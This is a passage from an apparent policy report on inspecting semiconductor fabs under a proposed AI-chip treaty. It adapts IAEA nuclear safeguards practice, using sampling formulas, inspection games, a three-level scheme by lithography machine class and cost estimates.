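Integrated safeguards are a lighter set of inspections for states that have earned more confidence. The state first accepts an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. After closer scrutiny, which may take several years, the IAEA may conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which means it has found no sign of secret plants. It can then relax routine checks at declared plants. At power reactors, for example, it can aim to detect the removal of spent fuel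 within a year instead of three months. The usual plan for a reactor is 9 PDI a year, including 4 for quarterly checks, so dropping those checks would leave 5.

Integrated safeguards plausibly reduce inspection, but not by this much. With 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022, a saving of 176 PDI per state would total about 12,100 PDI a year. Inspectors spent just over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, excluding quarantine, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. If two-thirds of those days included access to a facility, they amounted to about 9,700 PDI. Integrated safeguards would then have cut inspection by more than half, even though many of the 69 states have few nuclear facilities. A 2004 estimate put the saving at about 5 per cent of all PDI, which would be under 500 today.

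The result for data streams fails the same test, because 1,790 streams at 2.5 PDI each would have added about 4,500 PDI a year, nearly half of all inspection effort.

The data are probably too thin to support either figure. There are only 43 yearly observations for eight explanatory variables, most of which rose together, and no state was under integrated safeguards before 2001. The regression also shows the Additional Protocol having about as large an effect as integrated safeguards, but in the opposite direction. Since a state needs the protocol to qualify for integrated safeguards, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the model may have split a small net change into two large ones. When the number of inspections replaced PDI as the outcome, with all the other factors included, integrated safeguards had no significant effect.

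The regression therefore gives no good reason to think that remote monitoring creates work. It is consistent with the simpler explanation that inspectors use the days they save for other checks. A compute agency with a backlog of other sites to visit could cut its inspection days at every fab and still see no fall in its total.

### When the data stop

An inspectorate that no longer visits monthly depends on its instruments. Boyer and colleagues calculated the effect of a complete loss of data at enrichment plants of different sizes. They expressed it in significant quantities, the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb (75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium).

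If data reach the IAEA weekly and one transmission fails, 8 cylinders pass unseen through the 500-tonne plant. Two of them hold product, together about one significant quantity. At the 9,000-tonne plant, 96 pass unseen, with more than 16 significant quantities of product among them. With monthly transmission, one failure there would hide 412 cylinders. Boyer and colleagues concluded that a small plant could tolerate the loss of a month's data each year, but a large one could not.

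If the operator keeps the cylinders until inspectors have accepted the data, inspectors can recover from a failure by measuring the product and tails. Georges Besse II no longer has this requirement, which benefits Orano but makes inspectors rely more on Euratom's duplicate servers. A fab could store a week's output more easily than an enrichment plant could, since 23,000 wafers fit in about 920 standard carriers, but its customers would have to wait for their chips.

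False alarms can also use up the saving. Suppose instruments replace 11 monthly checks of 4 PDI each, and resolving an alarm takes two inspectors two days, which is also 4 PDI. Eleven false alarms a year would then cancel the saving. In a fab with 100 monitored scanners, each monitor would have to average about nine years between false alarms for the fab to break even.

Secrecy makes alarms harder to resolve. For operators who worry about leaks, Boyer and colleagues suggest sending the IAEA only a colour code each day, from green for normal to red for a total loss of data, and the detailed records less often. Fabs might well ask for something similar. But inspectors cannot confirm from a green code alone that the instruments have done the checks.

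### How much a fab could save

At a fab, instruments could replace only the repeated checks of what the scanners print. Inspectors would still have to count the machines each year and make surprise visits. If a treaty required only a count, there would be few visits for instruments to replace, so the savings should be close to zero.

Where inspectors check how the machines are used, the results from Georges Besse II and Tokai support an estimated saving of 20 to 60 per cent of inspection effort. The low end assumes that the agency maintains its own monitoring system and that this takes up much of the time saved. The high end requires another body to do that work, as Euratom does in France. Thirty per cent is a reasonable central value, because it matches both the Tokai result and an even split of the work at Georges Besse II. A fab that would otherwise need 100 person-days of inspection a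 year would then need about 70, or between 40 and 80 across the range. Megafabs could save a larger share than small fabs, because the number of physical measurements at Georges Besse II is now fixed regardless of output.

All of this depends on finding an equivalent of the uranium balance. The nearest candidate is a balance of exposures:

**exposures logged by all scanners = wafers processed × exposures per wafer + repeats**

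The fab in the earlier example processes 3,300 wafers a day with 75 exposures each, so its scanners should log about 247,500 exposures a day. A secret batch of wafers would push the total above what the declared output explains. But fabs strip and re-expose some wafers after a faulty step. If repeats made up 2 per cent of the declared exposures, an operator who falsely reported secret work as repeats could hide about 24,000 wafers a year. The balance also doesn't show which chips the scanners printed, so inspectors would need a trustworthy record of the masks as well. Inspectors at Georges Besse II can test the data by weighing a cylinder again, but inspectors at a fab would have nothing to remeasure once the wafer has gone.

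The savings would also come late. Even if developing and testing the system for a chip treaty took half as long as it did for Georges Besse II, the agency would spend its first six years inspecting by hand. It should therefore plan its initial staffing without assuming any savings.

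## How far random sampling can reduce visits

Monitoring instruments take years to develop, but an agency can use random sampling from its first day. If inspectors choose at random what to check and when, they need to check only part of what a state declares, because the state doesn't know which part they will choose. Inspectorates plan this with two formulas. One gives the number of items to check when a violation persists, such as a scanner missing from its declared fab. The other gives the number of visits needed when a violation is temporary, such as a month of secret production. For scanners, sampling greatly reduces the number of machines to check but reduces the number of fabs to visit much less.

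### Sampling machines

The formula for uranium cylinders works for any list of items:

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

Here n is the number of checks, N the length of the list, d the number of items falsified and β, as before, the accepted chance of missing them all. Suppose a treaty covers 5,000 scanners and a cheater has misdeclared 50 of them. For an even chance of finding at least one, inspectors need:

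5,000 × (1 − 0.5^(1/50)) = 5,000 × 0.0138 ≈ 69 checks

| Misdeclared scanners out of 5,000 | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 69 | 225 |
| 5 | 218 | 647 | 1,845 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |

The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of items falsified. Finding 100 misdeclared scanners in a list of 10,000 also takes 69 checks. Sampling therefore requires few checks only if the treaty can tolerate a fairly large violation, and 50 scanners may be too many. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month needs about 20 immersion machines, so 50 missing ones could supply two secret fabs of that size. Inspectors would need about 170 checks for an even chance of detecting the loss of 20.

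The 20 per cent column reflects a lower standard that the IAEA calls random low sampling. In their Los Alamos paper, Boyer and colleagues applied it to states with an Additional Protocol, which may have earned lighter checks. No state would yet have earned lighter checks from a new compute agency.

A scanner that has left its declared fab will probably still be gone the next year, so inspectors have another opportunity to detect its absence. If they draw a fresh sample of 69 each year, the chance of detection rises from 50 per cent after one year to 75 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

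A sample drawn from a state's list of scanners cannot include one the state never declared. To find such scanners, inspectors would also have to pick machines on the fab floor and look up their serial numbers in the list, though even this would not find a secret fab.

### Sampling days

For violations that come and go, the formula is:

**P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r**

P is the detection probability, T the number of days on which an inspector could see the violation, T₀ the number of days on which it could take place, and r the number of random visits.

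The Brookhaven team of Boyer and colleagues used this formula for an enrichment plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. In their example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by a fifth and uses the hidden part to enrich undeclared uranium. At 4.08 kilograms of uranium-235 a day, producing 75 kilograms takes 19 days. The operator stops during the two-week annual inventory, which leaves 351 days to choose from. Thirteen random visits then give slightly better than even odds:

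1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 = 51 per cent

Twelve visits would give 49 per cent, and 90 per cent would take 42.

The number of visits needed depends on how fast the operator works. Boyer and colleagues thought it unlikely that an operator would devote a whole plant to secret production. An operator who did would need only four days, and inspectors would need 61 visits for an even chance of arriving on one of those days.

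For a fab misused on 30 days of the year, nine visits are enough:

1 − (1 − 30/365)^9 = 54 per cent

A fab that processes 3,300 wafers a day and devotes 2 per cent of its capacity to forbidden wafers would take about 30 days to start 2,000 of them. At 10 per cent, it would take six days, and inspectors would need 42 visits.

A wafer takes two or three months to process, so inspectors who could recognise a forbidden wafer at any stage would have 60 to 90 days to find a batch, however quickly the fab had started it. Three or four random visits a year would then give an even chance of catching it. The Los Alamos team concluded that unannounced visits to enrichment plants can catch high enrichment only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days to make enough material for a weapon, which is likely only at small plants. Because wafers take longer than that to process, unannounced visits could work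 even at a large fab, but only if inspectors could check the wafers themselves.

### Mailbox declarations and surprise visits

The IAEA became interested in random visits because its duties were growing but its budget was not. *Short notice random inspections* (1990) describes studies of randomly choosing when to inspect and which plants to visit, as well as which items to measure. In a short-notice random inspection, inspectors arrive at an unpredictable time and announce the visit too late for the operator to hide a violation.

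The IAEA also needs a record that the operator cannot revise, so that it can draw conclusions about the days when no inspector was present. It usually uses a "mailbox", a sealed computer into which the operator enters declarations every day or after every operation. Aronson and Gordon (2000), in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*, say the approach works only if every item can be selected, the operator declares each item's contents before knowing whether inspectors will choose it, and the operator cannot change an item after they choose it.

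The IAEA tested the method in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes reactor fuel. According to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, the plant made daily declarations for six months, and inspectors arrived unannounced eight times.

Aronson and Gordon describe a harder test at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile. The mailbox there was an ordinary desktop computer in a sealed metal case. Plant staff delivered their data on floppy disks, and only the inspectors could attach a keyboard and read the files. The operator agreed to leave each cylinder connected for a set time, from 18 hours to nearly eight days depending on its size and contents. Inspectors made five surprise visits between December 1997 and July 1998, as well as scheduled ones. They compared the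 declarations with the cylinders, camera images and continuous weight readings. The IAEA concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted the declared 3.7 tonnes.

The main difficulty was typing errors. The IAEA wanted entries around the clock, so shift workers made them instead of the plant's accounting staff. Inspectors and the operator then resolved the many discrepancies for all but one cylinder. A fab could avoid most of these errors by having its wafer-tracking software make the mailbox entries automatically.

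Mailboxes also burden the operator, who has to hold material long enough for inspectors to have a chance of seeing it. The Brookhaven team calculated this holding time for their 1,000-tonne plant, assuming that each visit would take longer if there were fewer of them.

| Random visits a year | Holding time (days) | Length of each visit (days) | Total inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 |
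| 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 36 |

In every row, the number of visits multiplied by the holding time comes to about 200 days. Each visit gives inspectors access to whatever the operator is holding when they arrive, so halving the holding time roughly doubles the number of visits needed. Boyer and colleagues judged 10 to 14 visits a reasonable compromise between letting the operator ship uranium sooner and reducing the agency's travel costs.

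Boyer and colleagues recommended 14 random visits and an annual inventory, a total of 15 trips in place of the 17 to 21 that inspectors were then making. They expected the total effort to be about the same or slightly higher, with the benefit of a check for undeclared uranium.

Fabs have an advantage here because the time a wafer spends in process already serves as a holding time. If that time is 60 days, the 200-day rule gives three or four visits a year, the same as the formula for sampling days, and the fab would not have to delay any deliveries.

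### Machines saved and visits saved

The 69 checks in the first example apply to the whole world, but treaties bind individual states. Suppose the 5,000 scanners belong equally to ten states, and each state has misdeclared five of its 500. A worldwide sample of 69 includes about seven scanners from each state. There is an even chance that it catches someone, but only a 7 per cent chance that it catches any particular state. For an even chance in each state, inspectors need:

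500 × (1 − 0.5^(1/5)) ≈ 65 checks per state, or 650 in all

This is still only 13 per cent of the scanners, but the amount inspectors travel depends on how many fabs they visit. If each state has 25 fabs with 20 scanners each, 65 scanners chosen at random will be spread over 23 or 24 of the fabs. The agency would visit nearly every fab to check two or three machines in each, though an inspector who can check 50 machines a day could check all 20 in the same visit.

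It makes more sense to choose fabs at random and check every scanner in them. A state that knew this would put all five misdeclared scanners in one fab, so inspectors would have to visit 13 of the 25 fabs for an even chance of finding them.

| Plan for ten states with 250 fabs | Scanners checked | Fabs visited | Chance of catching a given state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 5,000 | 250 | 100% |
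| Random scanners, one worldwide sample | 69 | about 60 | 7% |
| Random scanners, sampled state by state | 650 | about 235 | 50% |
| Random fabs, sampled state by state | 2,600 | 130 | at least 52% |

For counting scanners, random sampling cuts both the number of visits and the certainty by about half. That may not be worthwhile, since inspectors can count the scanners at most fabs in a day. For checking how the machines are used, nine surprise visits a year would be a quarter fewer than monthly visits and much more useful, because an operator can plan a short violation around a fixed schedule.

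Other sources of information could reduce the number of visits further. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list fab inspections among ten methods, along with satellite images, whistleblowers and customs records. They consider no method foolproof but expect that each could cover for weaknesses in the others. If the other methods together had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the visits, four visits to the fab instead of nine would be enough for an even chance of detecting it by any method.

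### Losing surprise and missing violations

Both formulas assume that the state gets no warning of a visit and that inspectors recognise any violation they see, but neither assumption is likely to be fully true.

Even a short warning can give an operator time to hide some violations. At an enrichment plant, an operator could disconnect undeclared cylinders between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival at the feed stations. The Brookhaven plan therefore included cameras that inspectors could switch on when they announced the visit. A fab could not remove an EUV scanner in two hours, but it could move carriers of wafers in minutes. A copy of the wafer-tracking record, locked when the visit is announced, would serve the same purpose as the cameras.

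Travel gives a longer warning. Inspectors who need a new visa for each trip reveal their plans weeks ahead, so the Additional Protocol requires states to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Border officials will still see them arrive. An agency would also want to save money by visiting several fabs on each trip, but after the first visit the others could guess that they might be next. If a fab can hide its secret work within a day, only visits that come without such a warning count towards the nine. Basing inspectors near the main clusters of fabs would preserve more of the surprise but cost more. In the Westinghouse test, most of the inspectors came straight from the IAEA's regional office in Canada.

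If an inspector recognises a misdeclared scanner only half the time, the number of checks has to double, from 69 to 138 in the first example. Visits to the misused fab rise from nine to 17. If only one of 5,000 scanners is misdeclared, inspectors with the same recognition rate would have to check all of them for an even chance of finding it.

How often inspectors detect a violation depends on its type. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, studied plants that press uranium into pellets and seal them in fuel rods. They found that sampling could detect gross defects, such as a missing item, if inspectors had time for enough checks. But if the operator removed a little material from many items after loading the pellets into rods, sampling would probably miss the loss without cameras or other measures. A missing scanner is a gross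 defect, but one that spends 2 per cent of its time on forbidden chips is closer to a slightly underweight fuel rod, and an inspector could stand beside it without noticing the violation.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that include both kinds of error. If 2 per cent of checks on compliant scanners raised a false alarm, 650 such checks a year would produce about 13. The agency would have to resolve each one with a government that had done nothing wrong.

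### When a state plans around the inspectors

In the sampling formulas, the violation is fixed, but a state can choose its violation after studying the inspection plan. Game theorists have modelled this since the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the models in *Inspection games* and stress that an inspector can gain an advantage by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

The announcement must give the odds of an inspection but not the dates. In the simplest case, a state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors catch it. Cheating then brings no expected gain if the chance of detection is at least 1/(1 + b). The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and about 14 times the gain if it is 7 per cent, which is the chance each state faces under a single worldwide sample.

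A state can also count visits. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector with m inspections to spread over n periods, who always catches a violation in a period with an inspection. The best chance of inspecting in the next period is:

**p = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to m**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For three visits in 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain:

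p = (1 + 11 + 55) ÷ (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) = 67 ÷ 299 = 22 per cent

This is a little less than the 25 per cent that an even spread would give, because the inspector does better by holding some visits in reserve. The inspector recalculates the odds each month from the visits and months that remain. The formula does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which the inspector would not know.

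If the inspector publicly commits to these odds and draws lots in a way the state can verify, the state's best response is to comply while visits remain and cheat once they run out. In this example, there is a 55 per cent chance that the visits run out before the last month. If the penalty were nine times the gain, the inspector could begin with odds of only 9 per cent, and the chance of running out early would fall to 7 per cent. A severe, credible penalty can therefore replace some visits.

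A state can also shift its cheating to the scanners that inspectors are least likely to check. If inspectors never went to remote fabs, for example, the state would quickly notice and could misdeclare scanners there. If every scanner has the same chance of selection, the state gains nothing by choosing which ones to misdeclare. An agency can still sample some classes of tool less, as long as cheating with them is worth correspondingly less.

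These results count against giving each fab a fixed yearly quota of visits, because the owner would know when the year's inspections were over. The agency could instead decide at random each day whether to visit each fab, with a 9 in 365 chance of a visit. This gives a 53 per cent chance of catching 30 days of misuse, almost the same as with exactly nine visits a year. One fab might get five visits in a year and another 14, but the total across 100 fabs would usually be within about 30 of 900, so the agency could still plan its staffing. A treaty that limited inspections would have to set the limit for a whole group of fabs rather than for each one.

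## Which tools and sites could be checked lightly

An agency can check a machine less often if a state would gain less by cheating with it. EUV machines need the closest checking, because a wafer from an EUV fab yields roughly ten times as much AI computing power as one from the best fabs without EUV. Legacy tools need the least checking, since they can't easily print an AI chip's finest layers. Immersion machines are the difficult case. Inspectors could visit their fabs less often, but would have to count every machine.

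### What each class can make

heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have used EUV since at least their 5-nanometre processes (the name is a label for a generation of technology, not a size on the chip). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About 96 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power would therefore come from chips made at the roughly 20 EUV sites.

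SMIC's N+3 process shows how densely a fab can pack transistors using immersion machines. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers, has 107.7 million, and the process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips has about 224 million.

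The closest wires on SMIC's chip repeat every 32.5 nanometres, but the finest lines a single immersion exposure can print repeat about every 72 nanometres. SMIC uses spacers to make the finer pattern. The scanner prints coarse lines, a second machine coats their sides with a thin film, and a third removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each line, which halves the spacing, and a second round halves it again. Further exposures then cut the walls to length.

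All this is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres report that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need such treatment. They estimate that Chinese fabs spend 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, with as few as 20 per cent of chips usable. Tom's Hardware reported a similar yield for the AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, but experts doubt that going much further would pay, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*.

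Estimates of China's advanced wafer volume differ by a factor of three. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, put the output of all Chinese fabs below 20,000 such wafers, presumably also a month, and reported a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may be because the first figure is capacity and the second is output.

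Even the lower figure would support a lot of AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 contains two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 143 such dies fit on a wafer. Nvidia's current chips contain two dies about twice that size, and about 60 fit. A rough comparison is:

**computing power per wafer = dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × power per chip**

EUV: 60 × 60% ÷ 2 × 3.9 = 70 H100 equivalents

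Immersion: 143 × 20% ÷ 2 × 0.5 = 7 H100 equivalents

The figures for each chip's power come from Epoch AI. The yields are guesses. The 60 per cent for TSMC is based on its newest process, which has exceeded that in test runs, and the 20 per cent for SMIC is based on the Chinese reports. If SMIC's yield also reached 60 per cent, the ratio would fall from ten to about three. At 20 per cent, 20,000 wafers a month would make 3.4 million Ascend 950s a year, more than twice Huawei's expected output of all models. But other chip designers compete for those wafers, and Huawei is also short of memory.

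Legacy tools could print many of the coarser layers. The table compares the spacing of the wiring layers in N+3 with the finest spacing each type of machine can resolve: about 72 nanometres for immersion machines, 104 for dry 193-nanometre machines and 280 for the best i-line machines.

| Wiring layers, from the bottom | Line spacing (nm) | Least capable machine that could print them |
|---|---|---|
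| 1 | 32.5 | Immersion, with the spacing halved twice |
| 2 to 4 | 38–44 | Immersion, with the spacing halved once |
| 5 to 7 | 80–82 | Immersion, one exposure |
| 8 to 12 | 128–148 | Dry 193-nanometre, one exposure |
| 13 and 14 | 1,920–4,600 | i-line, one exposure |

Half the layers are therefore within reach of legacy tools, though SMIC may well print some of them with immersion machines.

Spacers also make the boundary between the classes less clear. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistors' fins, which are 32 nanometres apart, from a printed pattern with a spacing of 128 nanometres. In principle, a dry machine could print that pattern. The cuts and contacts would be much harder, because they must be positioned to within a few nanometres, and no company is known to make 7-nanometre chips without immersion or EUV. Still, the newest dry machines deserve more attention than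 an old i-line stepper.

### How the IAEA grades its effort

The IAEA sets its detection deadlines according to how quickly a state could turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its glossary lists 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

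The detection deadlines follow roughly the same order. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), inspectors aim to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion times it is based on, so a state could finish the metal parts before the IAEA noticed the loss.

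The IAEA also uses detection probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 per cent. Under its standard criteria, it chooses among them by the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, whatever the state. It considers a state's record afterwards, and may accept a lower probability or a later deadline for some tasks in states under integrated safeguards. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, describe this as giving the task a lower priority.

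How often a site needs inspecting depends on what it could make as well as what it makes now. Low-enriched uranium has the longest deadline, yet inspectors planned to enter the cascade halls of centrifuge plants 4 to 12 times a year because the plants could make more dangerous material. A fab that makes phone processors presents the same problem. SMIC uses its N+3 process for Huawei's phone processor and, according to Epoch AI, for the Ascend 950 AI chip, so a fab could switch between them by changing the masks.

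A fab with immersion machines but only a 28-nanometre process would normally need years to develop a more advanced one, but it could get one from another company. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. An agency should therefore grade a fab by the machines it has, regardless of which chips it currently makes.

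### A three-level scheme

If each site is assigned the level of its most advanced machine and the agency adopts the IAEA's three detection probabilities, the sampling formulas give the number of visits needed. For the first two levels, the calculation assumes a forbidden batch that spends 60 days in the fab. For legacy fabs, it assumes that five out of 450 are hiding newer machines or using their own for forbidden work.

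| Level | Between visits | Random visits | Chance that visits alone catch the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Continuous monitoring of scanners, masks and wafers | 13 a year at each site | 90% |
| Immersion | Production data shared with the agency | 4 a year at each site | 51% |
| Legacy | Yearly declarations | 20 of the 450 fabs each year | 20% |

These odds assume that inspectors always recognise a forbidden wafer when they see one. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 67 per cent at an EUV site and 29 per cent at an immersion site. The monitoring and shared data would then have to compensate for the lower odds.

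One objection is that the scheme is lightest where cheating is most likely. If a government agreed to limits on EUV, its next best option would be immersion machines, which are four or five times as numerous as EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the 90 or so machines China bought in 2024 alone could in theory process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year.

But immersion's inefficiency helps inspectors. To produce 100,000 H100 equivalents in violation of the rules, an EUV fab would need about 1,400 wafers, which a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month begins in half a day. An immersion fab would need about 14,000. If it starts 20,000 wafers a month and secretly uses a tenth of them, the work takes seven months, and forbidden wafers are in the fab for about nine. The chance that at least one of four random visits would coincide with them is better than 99 per cent. If the fab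 instead switched over completely for three weeks, the chance would still be 63 per cent. With a yield of 60 per cent, the chance would still be 83 per cent for a fab that used a tenth of its capacity.

This argument covers only declared fabs. At 60 immersion exposures each, the 14,000 wafers, or 38 a day, would need about 2,300 exposures a day, and one modern immersion machine can make 5,000. A secret fab would need many other kinds of equipment, but a single missing immersion machine could be enough for its most demanding layers. The agency therefore can't use a sampling plan that allows for the loss of 20 or 50 machines. Inspectors should count every immersion machine on each of their four visits, so that a missing one is usually noticed within a few months.

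The lowest level of inspection depends on that count. Spot checks at 20 fabs a year would probably miss an immersion machine hidden in a legacy fab, but inspectors would notice that it was missing from the fab it came from. They would not have that clue if a state had built the machine itself and never declared it. SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made immersion scanner, so the agency would also need to watch the machine makers. It could also spot-check legacy fabs with the newest dry machines more often than the rest.

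### Upgrades

A machine can become more capable after an inspector has classified it. Fedasiuk and Torres describe scanners that Chinese fabs bought legally and then upgraded for advanced chips. SMIC has been testing a Chinese scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones. In December 2024, the United States restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multiple exposures, though Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools.

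Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls to judge machines by measurable properties, such as wavelength, lens aperture, use of immersion and accuracy in aligning one layer with another. The same approach would suit a treaty. If every immersion machine is in the middle level, upgrading one from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre work does not change its level.

Changes that cross a boundary are rarer, but ASML sometimes converts old machines to a different wavelength. The IAEA already tracks similar changes at nuclear plants. It keeps a list of the equipment that determines what each plant can do, and the state has to report planned modifications that affect safeguards. A scanner's list might include its light source, lens, wafer stages and immersion system, with a seal on each part that would be hard to replace without the maker's help. Software can improve alignment accuracy without any visible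 change, so inspectors would need to check it separately, which they could do by measuring a printed wafer.

### Research lines, memory fabs and power-chip fabs

Power-chip fabs are the best candidates for light checks. Most have only legacy tools, so they would need new machines as well as a new process to make AI chips.

Research lines produce little, but an EUV research line could still matter. If it completed 100 wafers a month at commercial yields, it could make 84,000 H100 equivalents a year. Nuclear safeguards let a state exempt small amounts of material, but the exemption ends if the state processes the material or stores it with safeguarded material. A research line could be similarly exempt from most visits if it completed no more than about ten wafers a month and sent none to a production fab. Its scanners would stay on the agency's list and under monitoring, and any rise in output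 would end the exemption.

Memory fabs probably need more than light checks, even though they cannot make processors without extensive re-equipment. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking ordinary memory dies. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. That limit may ease as China's largest memory maker, CXMT, expands. CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation memory in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

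A treaty that inspected memory fabs lightly would therefore give up one of its best points of control. The agency could concentrate on the plants that stack ordinary memory dies into high-bandwidth memory, since counting stacks is easier than working out what a wafer is for. But controls on stacking would miss half of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, which use a slower memory closer to the kind in phones. Memory fabs should keep the inspection level set by their scanners, with inspectors spending less time on masks and more on where the memory goes.

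### Trusted states

The agency could also visit some countries less often, as the IAEA does under integrated safeguards. Cutting visits to a trusted state's immersion fabs from four a year to two would reduce the chance of catching a 60-day batch from 51 to 30 per cent.

States worry that such adjustments are unfair. When the IAEA proposed in 2013 to draw up a tailored inspection plan for every state, several governments questioned the idea at its Board, and the agency held six technical meetings with its members the following year. It promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and to consider only six factors. These include a state's technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors, but not its politics. Cooley and Moran tried to find a way to score these factors but concluded that general characteristics of states cannot be meaningfully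 quantified. Deciding how often to inspect a state therefore still takes some judgement, and a state that gets more visits than its neighbour can dispute the decision.

Nuclear safeguards also contain a larger inequality that a chip treaty could not copy. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA selects from that list. The United States and China would lead the proposed chip treaty and own many of the most important fabs, so exempting them would defeat the treaty's purpose.

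A new agency would do better to start with the same inspection rates in every state, varying them only by machine and site. After several years it could offer fewer visits to any state that met published conditions, such as accurate declarations and prompt access for inspectors. It could still count EUV and immersion machines the same way in every state, because even a state with a long record of compliance can decide to build a secret fab.

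## An estimate for the world's scanners

Brookhaven's researchers estimated the inspection effort for a treaty against producing uranium and plutonium for weapons by multiplying the number of facilities of each type by a typical number of person-days of inspection (PDI) a year. The same method works for fabs. If inspectors spent as much effort on every fab as on an enrichment plant, inspection would cost about €1.1 billion a year. Matching the effort to the machines in each fab would lower the annual cost to about €185 million, with a plausible range of €100 million to €430 million.

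### The weapons-material treaty

The Brookhaven studies covered the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel. They compared three versions of the treaty. The first would apply full safeguards to all civilian nuclear activities. The second would cover only enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and the facilities that store or process their products. The third would require broad declarations but lighter inspections, aimed mainly at new production. For comparison, the IAEA used about 8,200 PDI worldwide in 1993.

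| Version of the treaty | PDI a year, 1994 study (655 facilities) | PDI a year, 1996 study (875 facilities) | Extra inspectors, 1996 | Yearly cost, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | 28,975 | 35,143 | 850 | $280 million |
| Production plants and their output | 22,875 | 28,943 | 710 | $230 million |
| Lighter inspections | 8,296 | 10,126 | 240 | $80 million |

A few plants take most of the inspection effort. In the 1996 study by Dougherty and colleagues, reprocessing plants were 6 per cent of the facilities but took 61 per cent of the effort under full safeguards. Reactors were 42 per cent of the facilities and took 11 per cent of the effort, while the 40 enrichment plants took only 4 per cent.

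The longer list in the second study shows the same pattern. It raised the total by 6,168 PDI, of which 5,610 came from reprocessing in Russia and China, exactly the planning value for six large plants at 935 PDI each. Outside reprocessing, 202 more facilities added a net 528 PDI. The accuracy of this kind of estimate therefore depends much more on the days assumed for the most demanding sites than on the count of minor ones.

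The IAEA also estimated that such a treaty would take 25,400 PDI and $140 million a year, half of Brookhaven's cost. Dougherty and colleagues thought their list of facilities might be more complete, which would explain the difference in PDI. They could not explain the difference in cost per PDI, which was about $5,600 in the IAEA's estimate but about $8,000 in its actual spending in 1993. Two expert teams with decades of inspections to draw on used the same method on the same treaty, and their costs still differed by a factor of two. Fishbone and Sanborn described their totals as the consequences of alternative assumptions, not predictions, and an estimate for fabs calls for at least as much caution.

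### Choosing a unit

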